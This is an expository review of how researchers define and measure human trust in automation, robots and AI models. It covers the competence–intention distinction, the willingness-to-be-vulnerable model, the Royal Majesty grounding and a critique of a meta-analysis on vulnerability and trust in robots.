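# What it means to trust a robot or an AI agent: vulnerability, competence and intentions

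## Trust, reliance and the vocabulary of the field

Researchers in engineering psychology, robotics, computer science and philosophy study trust in machines. They examine how people come to depend on automation, robots or software agents for something that matters to them, and when they are right to do so. An agent here is a robot or software system that acts on a person's behalf with some independence. Researchers call the party who trusts the trustor, and the party trusted, whether person or machine, the trustee. They agree much less on what trust is. Some mean a willingness to accept exposure to harm, some a belief that the machine can do the job, and some a belief that it is trying to do the right job.

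Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, give an example of trusting a robot's competence but not its intentions. A passenger in a self-driving car is confident that it can handle any road, but doubts that it puts his safety ahead of getting him there early. More skilful driving will not settle this doubt. If the car overtakes on a blind bend without crashing, it shows its skill but also gives him more reason to worry about its priorities.

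Xie and colleagues express the passenger's two beliefs as questions about whether the robot is optimising the correct objectives and whether it can carry out the task under those objectives. They use a robot's "intentions" to mean its motives or its criteria for making decisions. To have a belief about the car's intentions, the passenger only has to suppose that its software weighs travel time against risk, and that it might weigh them differently than he would. He doesn't have to believe that the car has an inner life. Xie and colleagues also distinguish perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's estimate of the robot, from trustworthiness, which is the robot's real qualities, because someone with little experience of a robot can easily misjudge it.

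The remaining component is willingness. Even after the passenger has made up his mind about the car's skill and priorities, he may or may not be willing to ride in it with his life depending on how it drives. If he has a plane to catch, he may accept a risk that he would refuse on a Sunday outing, without changing his opinion of the car.

### From belief to behaviour

Whether a passenger who has taken his seat trusts the car depends on which step in a sequence we call trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that robot researchers still cite heavily, borrow a four-step sequence from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. First, a person forms beliefs from experience and available information. The person then forms an attitude, which is a felt evaluation of those beliefs. The attitude inclines the person towards a course of action, and the person takes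 that action if circumstances allow. Ajzen and Fishbein call the inclination an intention, but students of trust need that word for what the trustee is trying to achieve, so "willingness" is a safer term for the trustor's inclination.

The passenger might go through the links like this. He believes the car corners well and speeds up at amber lights. On balance he feels uneasy about it, but he is ready to ride because he is late. Then he rides, or he finds no car is free and walks.

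Definitions of trust differ in where they place it in the chain from belief to attitude, intention and behaviour. In 1967 the psychologist Julian Rotter defined it as an expectancy that one can rely on another's word, which puts it near the start. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention. Others treat it as the state of vulnerability that a person's actions have brought about. Lee and See place it at the second step, as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. "Agent" here covers people as well as machines. Trust in this sense is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour.

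It is useful to distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because the two do not always change together. Whether an operator switches on the autopilot also depends on their workload and their confidence in doing the job by hand. A researcher who equates trust with switching on the autopilot will therefore attribute the effects of these other factors to trust.

An operator may trust automation and intend to use it, yet not rely on it. The simplest reason is a lack of time to engage it; another is that setting it up would take more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a device they distrust because an employer or regulator requires them to use it, although Lewis, Sycara and Walker note in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) that operators in this position sometimes "creatively disable" it.

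Self-confidence affects reliance on automation more than one might expect. In the process control experiments that Lee and See review, operators with little confidence in their own skill tended to use the automatic controller, while those with high self-confidence and low trust in the controller tended to use manual control. A study of a car navigation aid found that its errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one, who had less knowledge of their own to fall back on. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system, even though the system copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. In a comparison of automated and human aids, people said they preferred the automated aids but were then more likely to leave them unused.

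The effect of workload is harder to interpret. People who had several tasks besides monitoring a highly reliable automated system missed many of its failures, while people who only had to monitor it caught nearly all of them. Later experiments with experienced pilots and with rarer faults gave the same result. One explanation is overtrust. Lee and See report another from Neville Moray, a founder of this line of research: if failures are rare and checking takes attention, checking rarely may be the best policy. Because the operator seldom checks in either case, telling the two explanations apart requires some measure of trust besides the behaviour itself. This is the best argument for keeping trust and reliance separate.

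In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) criticize economists who reduce trust to the probability that the other party will do as one hopes. In their view, trust rests on particular beliefs about the trustee, above all about its competence and whether it will actually do the task, and a probability alone leaves out the information that guides action. The same probability can call for different precautions. A passenger who puts the chance of a dangerous ride at one in a thousand will take the car only in dry weather if he is worried about snow, but will want a cap on its speed if he is worried that it will drive too fast. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that trust comes in degrees, while the decision to delegate (to hand over a task one could have kept) is yes or no. Each person therefore has a threshold of acceptable risk, and two people who trust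 a car equally can make different decisions about riding in it.

### How well trust fits the machine

A designer who wants people to sensibly rely on a machine needs to know whether their trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See describe this match in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and undertrust, also called distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a wide range of capability produces only a narrow range of trust. Suppose a car completes 99 trips in 100 without trouble on dry roads and 60 in 100 on snow, and a passenger would guess 85 and 75. He undertrusts the car on dry roads and overtrusts it on snow. His resolution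 is also poor, because his guesses differ by only 10 points while the true rates differ by 39. Yet the average of his guesses is within a point of the true average, so anyone who looked only at the averages would think him well calibrated.

Specificity is how narrowly a person's trust attaches to particular functions or moments. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity trusts lane-keeping and automatic parking separately, each on its own record, while one with low functional specificity has a single feeling about the whole car. When temporal specificity is high, trust follows the machine's capability from moment to moment, for example dropping when fog sets in, whereas trust with low temporal specificity responds only to long-run changes in capability.

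Lee and See take two terms from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley for the behaviour that results from a bad fit. Misuse is relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold, usually without noticing. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have done the job, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers in the 1980s. Overtrust tends to produce misuse and undertrust tends to produce disuse, but not always, because trust is an attitude and other factors also affect what people do.

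Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground near Nantucket Island on 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna separated. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which calculates position from heading and speed alone, and from then on the autopilot no longer corrected for wind and current. Small codes on the receiver's display marked the change, but no officer noticed them. An alarm should have sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own reckoning differed by more than 200 metres, but both now used the same gyro and speed readings, so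 they matched while the ship drifted. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they used figures from the same GPS. The error went undetected for more than 34 hours by the board's count (Lee and See give 24), and the ship struck a shoal 17 miles from where the officers believed it to be.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, listed the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" first among the probable causes. It also listed poor training, faults in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on several warnings. The second officer had told the captain that he had seen a buoy when he had not, and he did nothing when lookouts reported unexpected lights and then discoloured water ahead.

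The investigators could establish that the officers relied on the GPS, but they were more careful about the attitude behind that reliance. The NTSB concluded that the officers *may* have thought a second source of position unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. If so, their trust fit the GPS's long record but lacked temporal specificity, because it did not change when the receiver's state changed. Some of the misuse may not have come from trust at all. The officers did not know that the receiver had a dead-reckoning mode, so they could hardly have watched for a switch to it.

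The grounding raised only questions of competence, since nobody on the bridge had reason to wonder whose purposes the autopilot served. Lee and See also define calibration in terms of competence, as a match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. By that definition, the passenger's trust in the car's skill could be perfectly calibrated, and he could still be badly mistaken because he had misjudged its priorities. A definition that covers him has to measure trust against everything that makes the trustee deserve it, including its intentions.

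### From control rooms to robots and software agents

The vocabulary's focus on capability reflects its origins in the study of industrial automation. In the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with one another. He and his successors studied people who supervised industrial processes. In a typical experiment, a volunteer ran a simulated plant whose pumps could be controlled automatically or by hand. Bonnie Muir found that operators gave higher trust ratings to more reliable automation and used it more. John Lee and Neville Moray added that use also depended on whether operators' trust in the automation exceeded their self-confidence. A pump controller has a narrow job that everyone involved understands, so the main uncertainty is how well it works.

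Lewis and colleagues distinguish autonomous robots from conventional automation by their self-governance. Conventional automation performs the actions its designers programmed, while an autonomous robot can respond to situations that nobody foresaw. The person in charge can no longer list beforehand what the robot might do, so how it will choose becomes an open question. Even so, Xie and colleagues observe that most research on trust in robots continued to study capability.

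Work on software agents began earlier than this order of events suggests. In *Principles of Trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems), Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) defined trust for such agents as both a mental state and a social relation, and treated reliance on objects and tools as its most basic form. Lee and See (2004) cited several authors who expected trust to matter more as computers came to seem less like tools and more like agents.

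Robot researchers' definitions of trust draw on all of these traditions. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, surveyed 33 experimental papers on human trust in robots, all from 2018 and roughly the first half of 2019. These papers most often cite Lee and See's definition, which treats trust as an attitude, and two from 2011 by Peter Hancock and colleagues. One of Hancock's describes trust as reliance that influential others will not act against one's well-being, and the other describes it as a willingness to accept an agent's suggestions. The three definitions therefore place trust at three different links of the four in Ajzen and Fishbein's sequence.

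Law and Scheutz sort the research by what people trust a robot for. Performance-based trust is trust that the robot will do its task reliably and competently without supervision. Relation-based trust is trust that, as a social agent, it will be sincere and ethical with a person who may be emotionally vulnerable. A robot could earn enough performance-based trust for a critical factory job and never interact with the public. People in a nursing home might have relation-based trust in a companion robot that still isn't allowed to sort their pills.

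They found that studies often mix the two. In one study, the researchers wrote about people feeling safe to rely on social robots for physical or emotional support, but measured whether participants took a robot's advice on what to put in a drink for an alien. Only one of the 33 papers had a behavioural measure of relation-based trust alone, which was how much personal information people would share with the robot. At least four of the papers with behavioural measures gave no working definition of trust. The survey covers a short period and the surveyors sorted the studies by their own judgement, but the mismatch in the drink experiment is clear however the studies are sorted.

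Six years later, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, still report no consensus on a definition and quote Hancock's and Lee and See's as the prevalent ones, though they see growing interest in moral qualities as well as technical ones. They also use "reliance" in a second sense, common among philosophers, for the attitude people take to a dependable tool, as opposed to real trust in someone. A person can both trust a car and rely on it in Lee and See's sense, but saying that someone relies on it in the philosophers' sense may imply that he doesn't trust it.

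### The main models side by side

Most models of trust split it into parts, and the parts roughly match across models. Mayer and colleagues name three qualities of a trustee: ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the trustor) and integrity (keeping to principles the trustor accepts). Lee and See name three counterparts for automation: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that). They pair process with integrity, but the match is strained, since whether an algorithm suits the situation looks more like a question of competence than of principle.

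Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish what the trustee can do from what it will do. "Will do" covers persistence as well as motive, so a well-meaning trustee who gives up easily fails on that side. *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995) divides trust between colleagues into cognitive trust, based on reasons, and affective trust, based on emotional ties. This division concerns the trustor's grounds for trusting, and it matches the one between competence and intentions only because people tend to reason about skill and to feel other people's care. Researchers disagree about how far it applies to machines. Lewis and colleagues think cognitive processes may dominate when people judge automation, whereas Lee and See hold that trust in automation is also ultimately an affective response. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman,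 who built a trust questionnaire for robots called the MDMT, distinguish performance trust from moral trust.

| Model | Trustee in view | Can it do the job? | How does it go about it? | What is it trying to do, and for whom? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mayer and colleagues | Person in an organisation | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
| Lee and See | Automation | Performance | Process | Purpose |
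| Castelfranchi and Falcone | Person or software agent | Can do | (no separate term) | Will do |
| McAllister | Colleague | Cognitive | (no separate term) | Affective |
| Malle and Ullman | Robot | Performance | (no separate term) | Moral |

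## Trust as willingness to be vulnerable

Ability, benevolence, purpose and the other entries in these models describe the trustee. Mayer and colleagues use "trust" only for the trustor's willingness to be vulnerable. They were writing about managers and employees, and they complained that earlier researchers had confused trust with its causes and results. Their definition is narrow enough to keep the three separate. According to Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen's *Trust Us* (2024), researchers on trust in AI cite this definition and Lee and See's most often.

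### The definition, clause by clause

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor expects the other party to do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, and is willing to be vulnerable "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

Willingness to be vulnerable comes before action. A woman who would let a care robot lift her father out of bed already trusts it in this sense, even if the family never gets one. Mayer and colleagues state that a person can trust without risking anything, but must take a risk to act on that trust.

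Vulnerability means that the trustor has something important to lose. The sociologist Diego Gambetta described trusting someone as believing they are likely enough to help us, or at least not harm us, that we would consider cooperating with them. Mayer and colleagues describe their definition as close to Gambetta's, with vulnerability as the critical addition. Without this addition, we could say that someone trusts a robot to sort pebbles even if nobody needs them sorted.

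The expectation distinguishes trust from recklessness. A man who steps in front of a moving robot arm for a bet is willing to risk injury, but he trusts the arm only if he expects it to stop.

Trust is always trust to do something, because the trustor expects a particular action. Mayer and colleagues think people should answer the question "Do you trust them?" with "trust them to do what?" In their example, a manager trusts an employee with excellent technical skills to do an analysis, but not to make the first call to an important customer.

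Under the clause about monitoring, the trustor may be able to watch and intervene, but her willingness to be vulnerable must not depend on it. A nurse who lets a robot lift a patient only while she has her own hand on the stop button accepts much less vulnerability than she would without the button. To learn how far she trusts the robot, we would have to know whether she would take her hand off the button. Mayer and colleagues accordingly treat monitoring as a sign that someone is *not* taking a risk. They also suspect that strict controls can keep trust from growing, since people may attribute a trustee's good conduct to the controls.

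They add that the trustor must see the other party as acting with volition, and whether a machine can meet that condition is a separate question.

### From the grounds of trust to risk taking

Mayer and colleagues build a causal model around their definition. Suppose the woman with the care robot is deciding whether it should also give her father his pills.

She starts with a propensity to trust, a stable readiness to trust others in general. Before she knows anything about this robot, her propensity largely determines how much she trusts it. As she learns more, she also judges its trustworthiness, which for Mayer and colleagues means its ability, benevolence and integrity. Her propensity and this judgment then together determine how much she trusts the robot.

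She then compares this trust with the risk she perceives. By "perceived risk", Mayer and colleagues mean the gains and losses she thinks likely, leaving aside anything about this particular trustee. It covers how dangerous a missed dose would be and whether a neighbour looks in at noon, but not how often the robot makes mistakes. If her trust exceeds the perceived risk, she lets the robot give the pills, which Mayer and colleagues call "risk taking in relationship"; otherwise she keeps giving them herself. When she does let the robot give them, the result changes her view of its ability, benevolence or integrity, and so affects how much she trusts it next time.

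The words "in relationship" exclude gambles on nature. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but he does not trust the weather, because he is not making himself vulnerable to another party. His opinion of the weather forecasters affects only how large he thinks the risk is, since they do not control the rain.

In this model, competence and good intentions are grounds for trust, not trust itself. Two sisters could completely agree about the robot's skill and priorities and still trust it to different degrees, because one is warier of everybody. People can also trust before they have these grounds. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who doesn't yet know whether a manager wishes him well and can only find out by making himself vulnerable and seeing what the manager does.

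Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007) tested the model in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* by pooling 132 samples of adults in work settings and similar tasks. After correction for measurement error, trust correlated at 0.67 with perceived ability, 0.63 with benevolence, 0.62 with integrity and 0.27 with propensity. Each of the four still predicted trust when the other three were held constant. Trust correlated at 0.42 with risk taking, such as delegating an important task or choosing not to monitor someone, though this figure comes from only 13 samples with 1,384 people. A correlation of this size is consistent with risk taking depending on both trust and circumstances.

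Colquitt and colleagues found that, at the same level of trust, people took more risks with trustees whom they rated higher on ability and integrity. This does not fit the model of Mayer and colleagues, which assumes that a trustee's perceived qualities affect risk taking only through trust. Colquitt and colleagues suggest that good treatment also creates loyalty and a wish to give something back. The questionnaires may also have measured willingness poorly. All the trustees were people, and people probably don't feel indebted to a machine such as a pill dispenser, so the effect that trust does not explain might be smaller with machines.

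### Cooperation, confidence and predictability

Mayer and colleagues contrast trust with three things that researchers often mistake for it, one of which is cooperation. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. He looks trusting, but he sees little risk. Similarly, a warehouse worker may walk calmly among robots because a separate system cuts their power whenever anyone comes within a metre. If he trusts anything, it is the cut-off, and he might refuse to go near the robots without it.

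Mayer and colleagues draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to distinguish trust from confidence. Both are expectations that can be disappointed. A person who leaves home every morning without ever thinking of carrying a weapon is confident. A person trusts when he chooses one course over others although he knows that someone else may let him down. Most people who step into a lift are confident in this sense, since they don't weigh the chance of a fall against the trouble of taking the stairs. Someone who takes a driverless taxi for the first time, and considers calling an ordinary one, is in a position to trust it. By his hundredth ride he may no longer consider the alternative, and by Luhmann's test his trust will have become confidence, although he depends on the car as much as before.

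The third contrast is with predictability. If a boss always punishes staff who bring him bad news, they know they will be punished and so keep bad news to themselves. His predictability makes them less willing to be vulnerable to him. Similarly, a delivery robot that always takes the shortest route, through the flower bed, is predictable, but the gardener will not leave the gate open for it. So anyone who finds that a robot is consistent can't assume that people will trust it. This contrast does not count against Lee and See's definition, however, because the staff don't expect their boss to help them.

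### A patient without a choice and a user who sees no risk

If the only hospital within reach performs an operation with a surgical robot, a patient may consent to it without trusting the robot. Mayer and colleagues list a lack of alternatives among the reasons people cooperate without trust. Purdue University's *Why vulnerability matters for trust in organizations* (2026), an account of a recent study, distinguishes volitional vulnerability, where people willingly expose themselves to harm, from non-volitional vulnerability, where they have little or no control over the exposure. Trust arises mainly when the vulnerability is volitional.

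A patient who arrives unconscious is exposed without being willing. The woman who signed the form is a harder case, because she could have refused and lived with the disease. Her signature shows that she prefers the operation to the disease, but not what she thinks of the robot. For that, we would need to know whether she would still choose the robot if a human surgeon were available too. If she would, she was willing all along, since on this definition people can trust without having had the chance to show it. If she would rather have the surgeon, we could ask how long she would wait, or how far she would travel, to avoid the robot. Her lack of alternatives therefore makes her behaviour poor evidence of trust, but doesn't rule trust out.

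The other hard case is a man who lets his household robot carry a pan of boiling soup past his small son. It doesn't occur to him that the robot might stumble. He and his son are vulnerable, but he has not accepted any risk, because he hasn't noticed one. Mayer and colleagues require the trustor to recognise the risk, so on their definition he does not trust the robot. This is awkward, because he is the kind of user who worries safety engineers, yet we could not say that he trusts the robot too much. Lee and See's definition fits him more easily, because they require a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability but don't say that the person has to be aware of it.

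How awkward the result is depends on how specific the man's awareness has to be, which Mayer and colleagues do not say. The officers of the Royal Majesty knew that instruments fail and that ships run aground, but they did not know that their GPS receiver could switch to dead reckoning, so they cannot have been willing to accept that particular danger. If trust required people to have the particular failure in mind, hardly anyone could trust a complex machine, because hardly anyone can list the ways it might fail. It is more sensible to require only a general awareness that the machine could fail. The man with the soup might well show that awareness if someone asked him.

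The special sense of "perceived risk" mostly removes another difficulty, which is that trust seems to undermine itself if it requires risk. The surer a person becomes that a robot will behave well, the less risk he sees, so complete trust would remove the risk that trust requires. But however good the robot's record, the soup is still boiling and the child is still in the way. The possible harm is just as serious even as it becomes less likely, and the man can still trust the robot as long as he does not think the chance of harm is zero.

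### Attitude or willingness

Lee and See called the definition of trust as willingness the most widely used, and counted 203 citations of the article by April 2003. They still preferred to call trust an attitude, to keep it separate from workload and the other things that affect reliance. For example, a pilot who flies by hand to keep in practice doesn't think less of the autopilot. If trust were a willingness to use the autopilot, we would have to say she trusts it less.

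Defenders of the willingness definition can reasonably reply that the pilot may be willing to be vulnerable to the autopilot without wanting to switch it on. She may prefer to fly by hand today and still be ready to put her life in its care tomorrow. They can add that defining trust as an attitude leaves out this willingness, which is what makes trust matter. If someone admires a surgical robot for years but refuses to let it operate on him, it would be odd to say that he trusts it with his life.

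Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998), in *Not So Different After All*, reviewed definitions from several disciplines and combined the two ideas. They define trust as a psychological state comprising "the intention to accept vulnerability based upon ..." of what the other party intends or does. "Intention" here means the trustor's willingness. They add that trust is an underlying condition that can lead to or result from behaviours such as cooperating and choices such as taking a risk, but is not itself a behaviour or a choice. Many researchers have adopted this definition. Its drawback is that a study can measure only the expectations, or only the willingness, and still report the result as "trust".

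Wisniewski and colleagues propose to settle the dispute by separating the attitude from the willingness to be vulnerable and placing the attitude first. They call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness". A person weighs it against perceived risk and is then either willing or unwilling to be vulnerable. They reserve the word "trust" for that willingness. Whether the person then uses the machine also depends on circumstances such as workload. They give the example of a driver who says he trusts his navigation system to find the best route in rush hour, but stays on his usual road. He need not be contradicting himself, because he may think well of the system and still believe he is more likely to arrive on time by the road he knows.

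This order makes good sense of both definitions, but it alters the older model in two ways. Mayer and colleagues compare *trust* with perceived risk, which is a little strange if trust is already a willingness to accept risk. Wisniewski and colleagues read "trust" at that point as the attitude, and place the willingness after the comparison. This reading has some support, since Mayer and colleagues once call trust "such an attitude". Placing the willingness there makes trust a yes-or-no decision about one situation, whereas for Mayer and colleagues it has levels, and a person can keep the same level of trust in someone across situations.

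Wisniewski and colleagues also use "perceived risk" to mean what the person expects to happen *without* the machine, such as the driver's chance of being late on his usual road, whereas Mayer and colleagues use it mainly to mean the stakes. The newer definition takes in the person's alternatives, which matter a great deal to someone like the surgical patient.

In surveys of people at work, it has made little practical difference so far whether trust is measured as positive expectations or as willingness to be vulnerable. Colquitt and colleagues compared the two kinds of questionnaire and found that both related to the causes and results of trust in much the same way. But expectations and willingness should differ most clearly when the stakes change and the expectations don't, and studies of ordinary working relationships may seldom include such a change.

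### Fetching a mug and giving medicine

Suppose that a man believes his household robot does what he asks 95 times in 100. He believes this equally of two tasks, fetching a mug and giving his mother her medicine. Success at either task is worth 1 to him, on whatever scale he measures such things, and not using the robot is worth 0. A broken mug costs him 2 and a wrong dose costs him 100. The expected value of using the robot is the value of success times its probability, minus the cost of failure times its probability:

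- Mug: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85
- Medicine: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05

If he goes by expected value, he will send the robot for the mug but not for the medicine, even though he believes it is equally reliable in both cases. He would accept any robot for the mug that he thought would succeed more than two times in three, but for the medicine he would want one that succeeded more than 99 times in 100. A robot that he believes to be 95 per cent reliable is acceptable to him as long as a failure would lose him less than 19 times as much as a success would gain him.

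Lee and See could say that he trusts the robot equally for both tasks and that only his reliance differs. Wisniewski and colleagues would say that he trusts it with the mug but not with the medicine. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, his level of trust may be the same in both cases, but it exceeds the perceived risk only for the mug. All three descriptions fit the facts, so a researcher who finds that people won't let a robot handle medicine cannot conclude from this alone that they think it incompetent.

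His alternatives matter as well. Suppose that nobody else can give the medicine, and that a missed dose has a value of −10 for him. Using the robot still has an expected value of −4.05, but this is now the better option, so he will hand over the pills. His opinion of the robot has not improved, but like the surgical patient, he has no better alternative.

The example also shows that a person can judge a machine accurately and still make a bad decision about it. If the man wrongly puts the harm of a wrong dose at only 2, he will let the robot give the medicine, even though his estimate of its reliability is correct. Wisniewski and colleagues make the same point with a commuter who has plenty of time and an outdated navigation system. The system suggests local roads that may be jammed by the time she reaches them, and she would do better to stay on the motorway. She may know precisely how good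 the system is and still follow it because she has too little faith in her own choice of route. They conclude that calibrating trust to the machine's capability is not enough, and they call trust appropriate only when the person makes the decision justified by the real prospects with and without the machine.

They define a machine's trustworthiness by the gains and losses that follow from using it. A disadvantage of this definition is that the same robot, with the same error rate, becomes less trustworthy when it picks up the medicine. Keeping reliability and stakes apart, as the calculation above does, is clearer because a designer can improve the robot's reliability but usually cannot make a wrong dose harmless.

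### Perceived risk as a condition of trust in AI

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea of accepted vulnerability to AI models. Under its definition, a person trusts a model if she perceives it as able to do what she is counting on it to do, and accepts vulnerability to its actions. If she perceives no risk, there is no trust. To perceive a risk, she has to see some outcome as undesirable and as possible but not certain.

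Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who uses credit scores produced by an AI model. If a score is wrong, the applicant may default. The officer can trust the model only if she would mind a default and understands that the score could be wrong. An officer who doesn't care about the bank's losses fails the first condition, and one who thinks the model is infallible fails the second. Either of them might follow every score without trusting the model in this sense. They wouldn't distrust it either, because in this account distrust means refusing to be vulnerable to a model out of a belief that it is untrustworthy.

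Researchers who study explanations of AI decisions often show people a model's answers to a simple task and ask whether they trust it. The participants may already know the answers, and nothing happens to them if the model is wrong, so they are not vulnerable to its mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues argue that such a study measures neither people's trust nor the model's trustworthiness.

To illustrate the point, they examined the seven datasets in ERASER, a collection used to test explanations of language models. They looked for tasks that take a person real effort, so that she has a reason to depend on the model, and in which a mistake could do some harm. Only two or three of the seven met both requirements. One was a task in which the reader has to work out from an article on a clinical trial whether a treatment had an effect. The count is rough because they used text length as a stand-in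 for effort and judged the possible harm themselves. They also admit that even an easy task may call for trust if the stakes are high.

If they are right, a study in which participants risk nothing does not measure trust, whatever they write on the questionnaire. At most it measures what they think of the machine, which can still be worth knowing. Jacovi and colleagues point out that an expert can check whether a model reasons properly without being vulnerable to it, much as a teacher marks a class, but they regard this as assessing trustworthiness rather than trusting.

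A follower of Lee and See could reply that people still have attitudes when nothing is at stake. A passenger still has an opinion of his car when it is parked in the garage, and a researcher can ask him about it there. Mayer and colleagues would accept part of this reply. They hold that being willing to take a risk involves no risk itself, and they recommend measuring trust with surveys because behaviour shows only whether someone has taken the risk. Willingness can therefore also exist in a laboratory where nobody can lose anything, as long as the participants have in mind a situation in which they could.

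The objection then becomes that such studies may provide weak evidence, because people may not know what they would accept until they face it. The driver who praised his navigation system but stayed on his usual road shows how much words and actions can differ. Researchers can easily address part of this problem by asking participants whether they would mind the bad outcome and whether they think it could really happen. A more demanding test gives participants something real to lose.

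## What people put at risk with a robot

A man sends his household robot to the chemist for his heart tablets. It may come back without them. It may pay for them twice, or roll over his foot. If he has told it about his heart condition, it may tell someone he wanted to keep it from. If he lives alone and has come to treat the robot as company, he may grieve when the manufacturer withdraws it.

A person who trusts a robot risks a failed task, a leak of personal information, a loss of money, an injury and emotional hurt. They may accept some of these risks and refuse others, so we have to ask what they are willing to lose as well as whether they are willing to be vulnerable to the robot. An experimenter who wants participants to have something real to lose must choose among these losses, and the choice affects what the experiment can show.

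*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar list of performance, privacy, financial and physical risks, and adds security risk, the chance that criminals will interfere. Sherry Turkle, who spent years observing how children and older people respond to companion robots, is mainly concerned with emotional exposure, which that list leaves out. *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots for Interpersonal Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hannibal and Weiss, 2022) summarises her argument that people can become attached to a machine that only imitates care, and that the false sense of intimacy can do them serious psychological harm. This can happen even when the robot works properly, and a more convincing companion might do more harm.

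Experiments on confiding in robots have had more mixed results. In one that McKenna and colleagues cite, people watched an upsetting video about the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and talking to a social robot eased their feelings more than writing in a journal did. In another, people were more willing to tell potentially embarrassing things to a person than to a robot. The results are compatible because only the second experiment compared a robot with a human listener.

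### Disclosing and depending

McKenna and colleagues also describe Nienaber and colleagues' distinction between active and passive vulnerability. Trustors are actively vulnerable when they deliberately disclose something private or sensitive, and passively vulnerable when they depend on the trustee to perform a task. The man is actively vulnerable because he told the robot about his heart, and passively vulnerable while he waits for his tablets.

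"Passive" is slightly misleading here, since he chose to send the robot. The practical difference is what he can do afterwards. If the robot is late, he can ring the chemist and fetch the tablets himself, but he cannot take back what he has told it. He will know by evening whether the tablets have arrived, but he may never find out if somebody has read his medical details. People should therefore learn from experience sooner if they were wrong to trust a robot with an errand than if they were wrong to trust it with private information.

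A failed errand usually makes people doubt a robot's competence. A data leak is more ambiguous, because it may come from poor security or from a manufacturer that sells data to insurers. Money does not fit neatly on either side of Nienaber's distinction, because handing it over is a deliberate act, like telling a secret, but the person then depends on what the robot does with it.

### What the meta-analysis measured

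McKenna and colleagues studied how these kinds of vulnerability affect trust. They searched six databases for work published between January 2011 and June 2020 and screened 5,309 records. Only 21 studies met their criteria and reported enough data, and these yielded 36 effect sizes. They measured each effect with Hedges' g, the difference in average trust between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that average trust was half a standard deviation higher in one condition than in the other.

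The overall effect was 0.36, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.59. The results varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.74 to 1.45. When McKenna and colleagues removed four outlying effect sizes, the overall effect fell to 0.33 and the plausible range for a new study narrowed, running from −0.12 to 0.78.

They then sorted the remaining studies by what the participants were exposed to and estimated an average effect for each category.

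| What the person was exposed to | Studies | Effect sizes | Estimated effect (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A task that depends on a robot of uncertain competence | 7 | 15 | 0.49 (0.13) |
| A request for personal information whose use is unclear | 4 | 7 | 0.26 (0.20) |
| An economic game with financial risk | 5 | 10 | 0.26 (0.14) |
| A large, heavy robot close by | 3 | 3 | 0.13 (0.29) |

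McKenna and colleagues conclude from these figures that improving a robot's performance is the most likely way to increase trust, and that trust is particularly hard to earn when a robot is large or asks for personal information. They advise designers to concentrate on performance.

Their statistics do not support this ranking. In the first of their two models, the four averages did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.53). The gap between the highest and lowest estimates is 0.36, but its standard error is about 0.32, so chance could easily have produced it. The second model was significant (p < 0.001), but it tested only whether all four averages are zero. McKenna and colleagues write that each category has a significant effect, but in their table only the task category does. Even a significant effect for tasks would not show that the task category has a larger effect than the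 others. The estimate for large robots is so imprecise that the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.44 to 0.70, which includes the 0.49 for tasks.

The figure for large robots also depends heavily on the removal of outliers. Two of the four excluded effect sizes, −0.59 and −0.99, came from a study of a home assistance robot in this category. A plain average of all five effect sizes for large robots would be −0.27 instead of a small positive number.

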